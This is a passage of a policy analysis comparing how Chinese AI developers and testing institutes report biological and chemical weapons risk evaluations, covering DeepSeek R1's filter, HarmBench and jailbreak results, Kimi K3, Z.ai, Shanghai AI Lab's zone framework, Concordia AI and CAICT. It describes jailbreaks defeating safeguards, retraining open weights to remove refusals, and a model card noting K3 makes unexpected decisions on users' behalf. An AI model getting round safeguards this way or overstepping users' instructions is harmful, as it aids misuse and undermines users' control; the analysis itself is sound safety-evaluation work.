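If a developer's model card contained the line "Biosafety benchmark: 62", SemiAnalysis would presumably count it as a published result, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. The score could come from a safeguard test and mean that the model refused 62% of dangerous requests, so higher would be better, or it could come from a test of hazardous knowledge, where a higher score would be more worrying.

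McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, to prevent this kind of problem. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version applies to benchmarks on chemistry and biology, and comes with model examples and a three-page template that a developer can fill in. Its criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | What a report should disclose |
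|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability the test measures, how it relates to a weapons risk, what score would cause concern, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, how the authors wrote and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and what testers did to get its best performance |
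| Performance | The scores, how uncertain they are, and how many times testers ran the benchmark |
| Baseline | How people, such as experts, did on the same questions, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded about the risk, what evidence would change that conclusion, and whether those involved disagreed |

The elicitation criteria are especially relevant to open-weight models, because testing a model that still refuses harmful requests may not show what a copy retrained to comply can do.

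A developer can publish most of this information without helping anyone make a weapon, including the number of questions, the experts' average score and the state of its safeguards. Sample questions need more care, but a developer could write a harmless one in the style of the real questions.

STREAM assesses how well a company describes its tests. A company could meet every criterion even if its model was dangerous or its tests were poorly chosen, but a detailed description would at least let other specialists see that a test was poor.

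In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out, so the companies could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another. All three were weak on examples of test questions and on the full conditions under which testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

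The comparison has some limits. All three researchers had helped write the standard they applied, and they examined only benchmarks, not the expert red teaming and uplift trials that heavily influence a company's final decision. They also deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the results reflect best practice more than the industry as a whole.

That choice left out every Chinese developer, and no STREAM score for a Chinese report seems to have been published since. A developer that published one well-documented virology benchmark could score higher than a company with ten badly described ones, because STREAM scores depend on how each test is reported. But the standard can only be applied to chemistry or biology results that a developer has published.

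## What each developer's technical reports and model cards say

The model card for Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares the model with rivals on 45 benchmarks, from chart reading to legal research. None tests whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether it would refuse to.

Among the documents compared here, DeepSeek's safety report on R1 comes closest to giving a result for biological and chemical weapons. It includes a public safeguard test with some questions on these weapons, but DeepSeek gives only one overall score, which also covers questions about song lyrics, harassment and hacking.

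### The documents compared

The table covers five models from four companies. "None" means that the documents in that row do not address the subject, though the company may have covered it elsewhere. For example, the table leaves out Moonshot's technical reports on K3 and on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025). The entries for Z.ai and Alibaba come from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review of company documents, so they concern older models.

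| Developer | Model and document | Safety section | Biological or chemical weapons | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, safety report (2025) | Yes | Some questions in a public safeguard test, no separate score | A general rule to follow "local policies" |
| DeepSeek | V4, contents list of the technical report (2026) | None | None | None |
| Moonshot AI | K3, model card and launch post (2026) | None | None | None |
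| Z.ai | GLM-4.6, Future of Life Institute's review | Safety tests on the released version | Not mentioned | Outside the review |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, Future of Life Institute's review | Outside the review | Not mentioned | Outside the review |
| MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, StepFun | Not examined | – | – | – |

The last row is no evidence that those five companies publish nothing. Some of the 31 safety results that SemiAnalysis counted may be theirs.

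### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 and published its safety report that September, alongside an article on the model in *Nature*. The report describes the filter on DeepSeek's own chatbot and gives results for R1 with and without it. Including both sets of results makes the report unusually informative about open weights, since people who download R1 don't get the filter.

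The filter first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and eleven rules to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, whose review determines whether the system withdraws the answer. One of the rules forbids advice on "manufacturing dangerous items (weapons, ammunition, drugs, controlled biochemicals)". DeepSeek published the rules in full, so other companies can copy them, but it did not publish the keywords. It is therefore unclear how many biology or chemistry terms would trigger the review.

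DeepSeek reports R1's results on six public safety benchmarks. Most have little to do with weapons. One measures bias about characteristics such as age and religion, and another partly tests for needless refusals. HarmBench is the exception. It contains harmful requests in seven subject groups, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Higher scores mean fewer harmful answers, and R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it.

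DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property, because R1 agreed to requests such as writing out song lyrics. That can explain only part of the low score, which was 35.0% without the filter. Of the 400 text questions in the standard version of HarmBench, 100 concern copyright, so a model that failed all of them would lose 25 points. R1 lost 65. If DeepSeek used the standard version, R1 must have given harmful answers to more than half of the other 300 questions. The overall score doesn't show how R1 did on chemical and biological weapons, because it could have refused all or none of the questions on that subject and still scored the same.

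Some of the harmful material appeared only in R1's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. When DeepSeek judged only the final answers, the score without the filter rose to 58.0%. People who run the downloaded model can read all of the reasoning.

DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, 40 on each of 28 subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. The subjects include gambling, cults, crimes against animals and marriage ethics, but none is specifically about weapons. A question about a nerve agent could come under violence, threats to national security or other crimes. Even if all 40 questions on one of these subjects had been about nerve agents, and R1 had given unsafe answers to all of them, they would have added only 3.6 percentage points to its overall share of unsafe answers.

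The table shows the share of R1's answers that were unsafe. For HarmBench, it is the difference between R1's score and 100%.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek's own questions, all subjects | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek's own questions on crime | 28.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek's own questions, with jailbreaks added | 85.9% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek concludes that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the category most likely to include weapons. This is true only of the hosted chatbot, which has a filter that the downloadable model lacks. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions in that category, more than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1%.

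The jailbreak test shows the largest difference. DeepSeek combined its questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. With the filter on, the system rejected 87.3% of the requests and gave an unsafe answer to 4.3%. Without it, R1 gave an unsafe answer to 85.9%, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 29.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering number. It also advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a similar filter. That would protect users of an ordinary app, but someone who wanted help with a weapon could run R1 privately and would have no reason to add one.

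The scoring suits questions about everyday harms better than questions about weapons. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and rejected, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels for more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek prefers a safe answer, which acknowledges the risk and offers suitable cautions, to a plain refusal. In a 50-language version of the test, it gave five points for a safe answer and four for a refusal. That preference makes sense for a question about self-harm, where a refusal could leave someone without help. But when someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a refusal is usually the best response.

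All of these are safeguard tests. DeepSeek also measured R1's knowledge of biology and chemistry, but it used general science benchmarks and treated the scores as a sign of the model's quality. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, R1 scored 90.7% in biology and 89.8% in chemistry, where V3 had scored 80.1%. On GPQA Diamond, which has doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, R1 scored 71.5%, compared with 81.2% for human experts who could use the web. DeepSeek did not connect these results to any risk, and neither benchmark tests the practical troubleshooting that the Virology Capabilities Test measures.

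DeepSeek took four of the six benchmark results from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford University, and ran the other two benchmarks itself. It copied the HELM results in April 2025, three months after the release, so they could not have affected the decision to publish the weights. DeepSeek may have run some of its own tests before the release.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's technical report on its next major model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no entry for safety in its contents list. The list covers the model's architecture, the computing systems behind it, its training and its performance, with separate entries for Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. DeepSeek could still have put a safety result in one of these sections, or it could publish one later, as it did for R1.

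A test for weapons risk would be more useful for V4 than for R1, because V4 is far more capable. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the strongest version as the new leader among open models and estimates that its reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the world's best models. DeepSeek has published the weights.

Under the policy DeepSeek announced in December 2026, a model with that description would probably be at level L2, so if DeepSeek were releasing it today, it would have to test the model without guardrails, among other things, before publishing the weights. V4 came out before the policy, so DeepSeek did not break a promise, and it may have run similar tests internally.

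DeepSeek tested R1 with its filter switched off, which is one way to test a model without guardrails. But R1 kept the refusals it had learned in training, which Anthropic's "helpful-only" copies lack. If DeepSeek's new test only switches off the filter, it will underestimate what people could do with the weights, because they can remove the refusals with further training.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

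Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. Moonshot first offered it through its own website, apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. A company could use such an interval to test a model and watch how people misuse it before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions only technical work with the firms that would host the model and with open-source developers.

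Neither the launch post nor the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, contains a safety section. The launch post does list three limitations:

- K3's answers can become unstable if the software around it drops its earlier reasoning.
- It can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.
- It is noticeably less pleasant to use than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second is a safety problem in a broad sense, and Moonshot recommends giving K3 explicit instructions about its limits. None of the three is about deliberate misuse.

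The model card gives refusal figures only for other companies' models. One of Moonshot AI's in-house coding benchmarks includes cybersecurity and safety tasks that some models declined. Out of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 handed 13 to a weaker model and refused one, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot gave no figure for K3, so readers can't tell whether it attempted all 80.

K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a general science benchmark, about the same as Claude Fable 5 (92.6%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1%). That is 12 points above human experts, whereas R1 had scored 10 points below them a year and a half earlier. Moonshot would need more specific tests to find out whether K3 could help with a weapon, because general science scores can't show this.

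Moonshot also presents K3 as a research assistant. In one demonstration, K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, work that Moonshot AI estimates would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It compared more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. Combining scattered literature is one of the skills that testers look for in biology too. According to the Future of Life Institute, experts who tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known biological and chemical weapons found it strong at combining published work and weak at tasks that needed new ideas. Moonshot's demonstration gives some reason to ask whether K3 has the same strength.

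Moonshot may have answered part of this question in K3's technical report. Diogenes's study notes on the model, *Kimi K3*, describe a 47-page report and list a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results worth knowing, but don't say who ran it. The notes' overview mentions no similar evaluation for biology or chemistry. If Moonshot ran the cyber evaluation, it has published a test in one of the three areas where SemiAnalysis looked for tests of frontier models.

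A newer version, K3.1 Pro, followed K3 within three months, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was trying it on 23 October. The K3 documents do not show what Moonshot tested or published for K3.1 Pro.

### Z.ai and Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review compared what eight companies had published about tests of their main models. For Z.ai's GLM-4.6, it found no mention of tests for biological or chemical risk, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research or scheming against developers. It noted that the final safety tests used the same version that the company released. If a company retrains a model after its last test, the published results describe a different model from the one people use.

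The entries for Qwen3-Max and R1 show no such tests either. The R1 entry is consistent with DeepSeek's report, because the Future of Life Institute was looking for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the report describes tests of safeguards.

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not published safety frameworks when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its summer index in June 2026, and all three received an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek has since published its risk policy. The institute praised Z.ai, the only one of the three to answer its questionnaire, for its arrangements to respond to incidents and limit threats from models used inside the company. It also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than the other Chinese companies about how its models misbehave.

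Z.ai has also changed a model's release because of a safety concern. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's dual-use risks, and would help open-source developers check their projects for vulnerabilities. That offer suggests that Z.ai was mainly worried about cyberattacks.

A staged release protects better against cyberattacks than against biological or chemical weapons. If trusted developers get a model early, they can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. No comparable repair exists for knowledge of pathogens or toxic chemicals. A delay would still give Z.ai time to run a biological test and hold back the weights if the result was bad, but Z.ai's announcement is not evidence that it ran such a test.

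In July, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told staff that the company planned to commit about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) to making AI systems more explainable. Such research could eventually help testers determine what a model knows even when it refuses to answer, but it does not replace testing the models Z.ai is releasing now.

### Brief disclosures by other developers

A developer can publish useful test results in much less space than Anthropic's system cards, which run to hundreds of pages and might be hard for a smaller company to match. Epoch AI had found no published biological evaluations from xAI by mid-2025. That August, xAI put results for four benchmarks in Grok 4's model card: the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The Future of Life Institute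 cites a single page for all four results.

xAI did not say which score would have led it to delay the release, and two of the four benchmarks came from WMDP, which was largely saturated by then. Readers can still compare Grok 4 with other models on the same questions.

Meta published less information about Llama 4. It said experts had designed evaluations of whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks with biological or chemical weapons, but it didn't publish the methods or results. Readers can tell that Meta considered the risk, which is more than they can learn from the documents on K3, but they can't judge how risky the model is.

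The Chinese models' scores on at least one such benchmark are public because another developer ran it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical threats, on which GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5%, Kimi K3 77% and Beam itself 62.4%. According to the report, a high score does not demonstrate that a model could help anyone make a chemical weapon. But Z.ai and Moonshot could each have reported their models' scores in one line of a model card.

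### Filters that downloaded models lack

DeepSeek is the only company in the comparison whose documents both describe the filter on its hosted service and measure its effect. Moonshot's model card and launch post mention no filter for K3, though the hosted version seems to have one. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where the provider's filter was active, to the official weights running on another company's servers without a filter.

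According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's strategy is for the Qwen team to work on the model's safety and for Alibaba's security team to add a second layer of protection. Someone who downloads one of Alibaba's open-weight models would normally get only the safeguards that the Qwen team trained into it.

A safety score in a model card can therefore mislead readers unless the developer specifies which version it tested. If DeepSeek had published only the results with its filter, R1 would have looked safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on DeepSeek's own questions, with 8.5% unsafe answers against 10.7%, or 4.3% against 26.2% with jailbreaks added. Both comparisons would have been correct for the chatbot but badly wrong for the downloaded model. DeepSeek published results with and without the filter, but only for broad groups such as crime and discrimination, not for biological or chemical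 weapons.

### References to Chinese rules

DeepSeek's safety report on R1 and Moonshot's two documents on K3 don't give a filing number or cite the national standard. This doesn't suggest that the companies failed to file, because the filing number belongs to the public-facing service and appears on the CAC's list, while a model card is mainly for developers around the world who want to use the weights.

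DeepSeek's test nevertheless closely resembles the standard in places. One of its subjects covers breaches of business ethics, infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition, which are the four risks the standard names under commercial violations. The test and the standard also share many categories of discrimination. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and the 2024 technical document already contained the same list, so DeepSeek probably had the list in mind when it wrote its questions. This would help explain why its test has no subject for weapons.

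DeepSeek's approach only partly resembles the standard. DeepSeek added subjects such as family ethics, and its filter rules refer to "universal values", whereas the standard refers to core socialist values. The company also tested R1 against jailbreaks, which the standard does not require.

DeepSeek's results also show how much passing depends on the questions. The 2025 standard requires at least 90% of a model's raw answers to be free of the listed risks. On DeepSeek's own questions, only 74.8% of R1's answers were free of unsafe content without the filter. The standard was not yet in effect when DeepSeek released R1, and R1 might well have passed with different questions. A company that writes its own question bank has a good deal of control over how hard the test is.

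The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving safety too much to the regulator. Its reviewers called this approach "complete passivity" when discussing the most extreme risks from future AI systems. The criticism also applies fairly well to biological and chemical weapons, which the standard doesn't list.

Local rules might not require developers to test for biological and chemical weapons risk any time soon. Shenzhen has required advance assessment of high-risk AI applications since 2022, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the regulation does not specify which risks to assess. The institute also describes a draft standard from Shanghai, home of MiniMax and StepFun, for testing models that handle text, images, voice and video. The draft lists help with developing biological or chemical weapons as a dangerous capability, but the evaluations it sets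 out for developers cover only help with cyberattacks, such as malicious code and phishing emails.

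## Biological and chemical risk tests run by Chinese institutes

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, published biology and chemistry scores for eight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shortly before, Ho and Berg had searched for published tests of this kind by the companies themselves and found none. Two other Chinese organisations also act as outside testers. Concordia AI, a research group which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, tracks models from 15 developers, and the state-backed institute CAICT evaluates models that companies choose to enter.

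### Green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Lab interprets its results with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The first version came out in July 2025, and version 2.0 has since followed. The voluntary framework defines "red lines", outcomes the two organisations consider unacceptable, and "yellow lines", early warnings that a model may be getting close to a red line. A model's position relative to these lines puts it in one of three zones.

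| Zone | What the developer should do | If it wants to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it | Publish them, with basic safety practices and documentation |
| Yellow | Strengthen protections and control who can use the model | Release in stages, give access only to vetted users, or offer the model through an interface while deciding |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend the release |

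The last column comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai.

Under the framework, a model's zone depends on its biology score, who might misuse it and what resources they would have. For biological risks, Shanghai AI Lab distinguishes four kinds of potential misusers, from novices working at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers. The same ability can matter much more to some of them than to others. For instance, experts expect help with failed experiments to make more difference to a novice than to a large organisation with its own specialists.

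For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society could withstand an attack, which depends partly on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release now but acceptable in a few years, if defences improve. They recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor or recall a downloaded copy. They also want developers to test what a skilled person could get out of the model by retraining it.

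Version 2.0 sets red lines for both biological and chemical risks. But Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all these factors together instead of setting a separate test for each. This makes sense for such varied risks, though it also gives a developer that wants to publish its weights a lot of room to argue that its model belongs in the green zone.

Z.ai, which helped write the companion document, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of dual-use risks. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined the model first, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their account doesn't specify whether these evaluations covered biology or chemistry. There is also no guarantee that Z.ai will apply the companion document's recommendations to its next model.

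### The July 2025 study

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical risks. Two of the models came from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, all with open weights. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper reports 21 sets of results because it tested three of the 18 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

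They ran public benchmarks with open-source software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so other testers can repeat the work. The benchmarks include both capability evaluations and safeguard tests. The table shows selected results for four models. R1 is the version DeepSeek released in May 2025. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized Alibaba model, tested with its reasoning switched on.

| Test | Human experts | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | OpenAI o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
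|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | | | | |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 38.4% | 20.9% | 18.9% | 45.1% | 44.6% |
| Fixing protocols, multiple choice (ProtocolQA) | 79.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 60.5% | 86.3% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 43.3% | 78.9% | 67.2% | 71.8% | 64.7% |
| **Harmful requests refused** | | | | | |
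| Biology, SciKnowEval | – | 84.5% | 35.7% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Biology, SOSBench | – | 50.4% | 19.0% | 74.8% | 87.7% |
| Chemistry, SciKnowEval | – | 18.5% | 3.1% | 45.4% | 21.8% |
| Chemistry, SOSBench | – | 61.0% | 41.8% | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They still show that evaluations of Chinese models' biology and chemistry capabilities were being done and published well over a year ago.

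The results on laboratory work were mixed. R1 scored highest of any model on ProtocolQA, 2.1 points below the experts. On BioLP-Bench it managed about half the experts' score, while o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 outscored the experts. The most likely explanation is that ProtocolQA is multiple choice, while in BioLP-Bench the model has to find the mistake itself, as a person with a failed experiment would.

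Every model, including an Alibaba model small enough to run on a good laptop, scored higher than the experts on hazardous knowledge in both biology and chemistry. This is limited evidence of danger because each human score came from two experts working without outside resources, and Shanghai AI Lab thinks the biology benchmark may be saturated.

The refusal results varied much more. DeepSeek's V3 refused 12.8% of the SOSBench biology requests, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 95.6%. Shanghai AI Lab suggests that reasoning may undermine safeguards, and Qwen3-32B fits that pattern, refusing 79.1% of the SciKnowEval biology questions without reasoning and 35.7% with it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more of the SOSBench biology requests when it reasoned, and R1 refused far more than V3, which has no reasoning mode.

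Refusals were weakest on the SciKnowEval chemistry questions. In 10 of the 21 sets of results, the model refused fewer than 10% of them, and one Alibaba model refused just 1.3%. Shanghai AI Lab calls these questions explicitly dangerous, but Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 83.2% of the chemistry requests in SOSBench, refused only 21.8% of them. It is unclear from the scores alone whether nearly every developer's chemistry safeguards shared a gap or many of the questions looked harmless even to cautious models.

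### From test scores to yellow lines

To place models in zones, Shanghai AI Lab converted the results into three "safety scores" and proposed a yellow line for each. A lower score means more risk, so a model crosses the line when its score falls below it.

For laboratory troubleshooting, the safety score is the average share of wrong answers on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. The yellow line is 41.3%, the experts' average error rate, and a model crosses it by making fewer mistakes than the experts.

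The biology score averages the share of wrong answers on each of two knowledge tests and the share of harmful requests refused on each of two safeguard tests. The line is at 55%, roughly what a model would score if it knew as much as an expert and refused 80% of harmful requests. The chemistry score works the same way with three knowledge tests, and its line is at 51.3%. The researchers had no expert results for some of the knowledge tests, so they provisionally assumed experts would score 80%.

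Applying these formulas to the published results gives the following safety scores:

| Safety score | Yellow line | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | OpenAI o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 41.3% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| Hazardous biology | 55% | 40.1% | 21.2% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 51.3% | 38.8% | 35.4% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

None of the 18 models crossed the line for troubleshooting. Nearly all, including all eight Chinese models, fell below the lines for both biology and chemistry. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's smallest Llama model stayed above the biology line, and only the Llama model stayed above the chemistry line.

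Shanghai AI Lab concluded from these numbers only that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said stronger claims would need a detailed study of how people might actually misuse the models, and it described the yellow lines as a preliminary reference.

That caution is justified because the biology and chemistry scores mix knowledge with refusals. A model that answers every biology question correctly and refuses every harmful request gets a safety score of 50%, and so does a model that gets every question wrong and refuses nothing. Both are in the yellow zone, although the first is an expert with good safeguards and the second is useless to an attacker. A developer would need to respond to them very differently, so the separate results are more informative than the combined score.

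Combining knowledge and refusals in one score is especially misleading for models with open weights. If someone retrained R1 to refuse nothing and its knowledge stayed the same, its biology score would drop from 40.1% to 6.3%. Users can't retrain Claude Sonnet 4 this way because Anthropic does not publish its weights.

The study also reported that no model had crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, this was a judgement, because the researchers proposed numerical thresholds only for yellow lines, and question sets can't show whether a model would lead to an unacceptable outcome in the real world. The judgement was reasonable for models of that generation.

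Shanghai AI Lab lists several reasons why its tests may have understated the risk. The researchers made little effort to bring out each model's best performance, and they had no access to more demanding private question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test. They also ran some benchmarks without the search tools that models are meant to have when answering the questions. The best models were already close to the threshold on troubleshooting, and the lab thought better prompting might have pushed some across it.

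Another limitation is that the lab ran no uplift trials, so its results may overstate the risk. It notes that earlier studies found no significant uplift from models that did well on WMDP, compared with using the internet.

### The February 2026 edition

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the study with a much better selection of Chinese models. Eight of the 13 models listed are Chinese. They come from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, and include both closed models, such as ByteDance's Doubao, and open-weight ones.

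Liu and colleagues updated the tests of cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, self-replication and AI systems that change their own behaviour as they gain experience. They kept biological and chemical risks in the overall list but ran no new experiments on them. The two editions together therefore contain biology and chemistry scores for only two of the nine developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and only for models from mid-2025 or earlier.

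The update was a missed opportunity, since the researchers already had the benchmarks and access to the newer models. Several of the 2025 question sets would have been of limited use by then because most models scored so high on them, but the refusal tests and BioLP-Bench could still have shown differences between developers.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers more developers on biology and chemistry, and follows them over time. It also tracks risks from cyberattacks and loss of control. In each area, a model receives a capability score and a safety score. For biology and chemistry, the safety score depends heavily on how often the model refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

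The first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and 15 developers from around the world. Over the previous year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 38% in biology and 17% in chemistry. These figures track the riskiest model so far, so they can't fall when a company improves its next release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax apparently did improve, since their models' indices rose early in the year and then fell in both subjects. The indices of Tencent's Hunyuan models climbed steeply in biology, while those of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in both subjects.

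Concordia AI found that four models now beat human experts on BioLP-Bench, and two beat them on a set of difficult problems about planning DNA cloning experiments. It also found that the models' knowledge relevant to chemical weapons had risen only slightly during the year and differed little between models.

The safeguard results were worse:

| Refusal test | Models that refused more than 80% | Models at the low end |
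|---|---|---|
| Biology, SciKnowEval | 40% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| Biology, SOSBench | 15% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |
| Chemistry, SOSBench | 30% | 25% refused fewer than two fifths |

Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods on the models, using many kinds of harmful requests. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. A Chinese model that refused a direct question about a pathogen might still have answered a disguised one, though this test did not measure biology separately.

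In May 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China summed up the platform's first-quarter report in the headline "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Misuse includes biological and chemical weapons, so models had probably become better at refusing requests for help with them. But after Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July, the newsletter's headline on the new results was "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold".

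The second headline does not identify the threshold, the models or the kind of risk, though it sounds far more serious than anything in the first report. The risk could be biological or chemical, or it could involve only cyberattacks or loss of control, so the headline alone is not evidence that a Chinese model has reached a dangerous level in biology or chemistry. The two headlines are compatible, because a risk index can rise while safeguards improve if models become more capable even faster. Concordia AI may also have changed how it calculates the index in version 2.0, which could explain part of the increase.

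### CAICT's evaluations

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI choose which models to test, while CAICT asks companies to volunteer theirs. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes the plan for the first round of 2026. Companies would register their models, and CAICT would test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

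The evaluations fall into five categories: AI models, the platforms companies use to develop them, applications, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. The individual tests that ChinAI picks out cover topics such as the safety of coding models and AI smartphones, and how much programming AI does on its own, but none of them is about weapons.

These are only examples from a longer list, and CAICT had added "frontier risks" to its safety benchmark that February, so the 2026 round may have included questions on biological or chemical weapons. The label doesn't guarantee this, since Shanghai AI Lab's February update was also about frontier risks and contained no new tests on either subject.

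Earlier rounds give some idea of what CAICT publishes. In July 2025 it released an assessment of how safe 15 models were at coding (nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT has also tested models against attacks meant to draw out harmful content. It reported that such attacks raised the rate of harmful output by 200% for one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025.

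CAICT did not name that model, and ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results. Anonymous results can reveal a weakness common across the industry, but a hospital or software company can't use them to choose between two models. Companies that expect to do badly can avoid certification, so a list of certified models may make the industry look better than it is.

A future CAICT test for weapons risk could be valuable even if most of the public results were anonymous. CAICT has persuaded leading developers to take part in its work, and it would presumably tell each company how its own model had done. The company could then fix a problem that had not been made public, though outsiders would have to trust that it did.

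### Independence from the state and the developers

None of the three organisations is fully independent of both the Chinese state and the companies, but their ties differ.

Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed institute that also develops its own models, the Intern series, none of which was among the 18 it tested in 2025. Despite its state ties, it published poor results for Chinese companies, including the 1.3% refusal rate of an Alibaba model. It also published poor results for foreign developers. The study gives scores for individual models, so others can run the same benchmarks and compare, which makes any bias easier to detect.

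Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with the organisations it writes about. It wrote one framework with Shanghai AI Lab and another with Z.ai, a leading developer. The partnership with Z.ai is relevant when comparing Z.ai's scores with those of its rivals, though it doesn't mean that Concordia AI scores Z.ai leniently.

Concordia AI is also one of the main English-language sources on the subject. Besides the newsletter and the platform, it publishes the report *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out in July with an interactive website. Foreign readers who consult several of these publications may be getting only one organisation's view.

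Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI both found that models were weak at refusing harmful biology and chemistry requests, but the two findings are not fully independent. Concordia AI's platform uses many of the same benchmarks as the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, including BioLP-Bench and SOSBench, and Liu and colleagues thank Concordia AI for its collaboration on that study.

CAICT has the closest ties to government. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the four people who wrote one CAICT report came from CAICT, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT also relies on the alliance, the body behind the December 2024 safety commitments, to get companies to take part in its evaluations. CAICT is therefore well placed to make a new test common practice, but it has reasons to avoid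 embarrassing the companies it needs as participants.

### Whether the results count in filing

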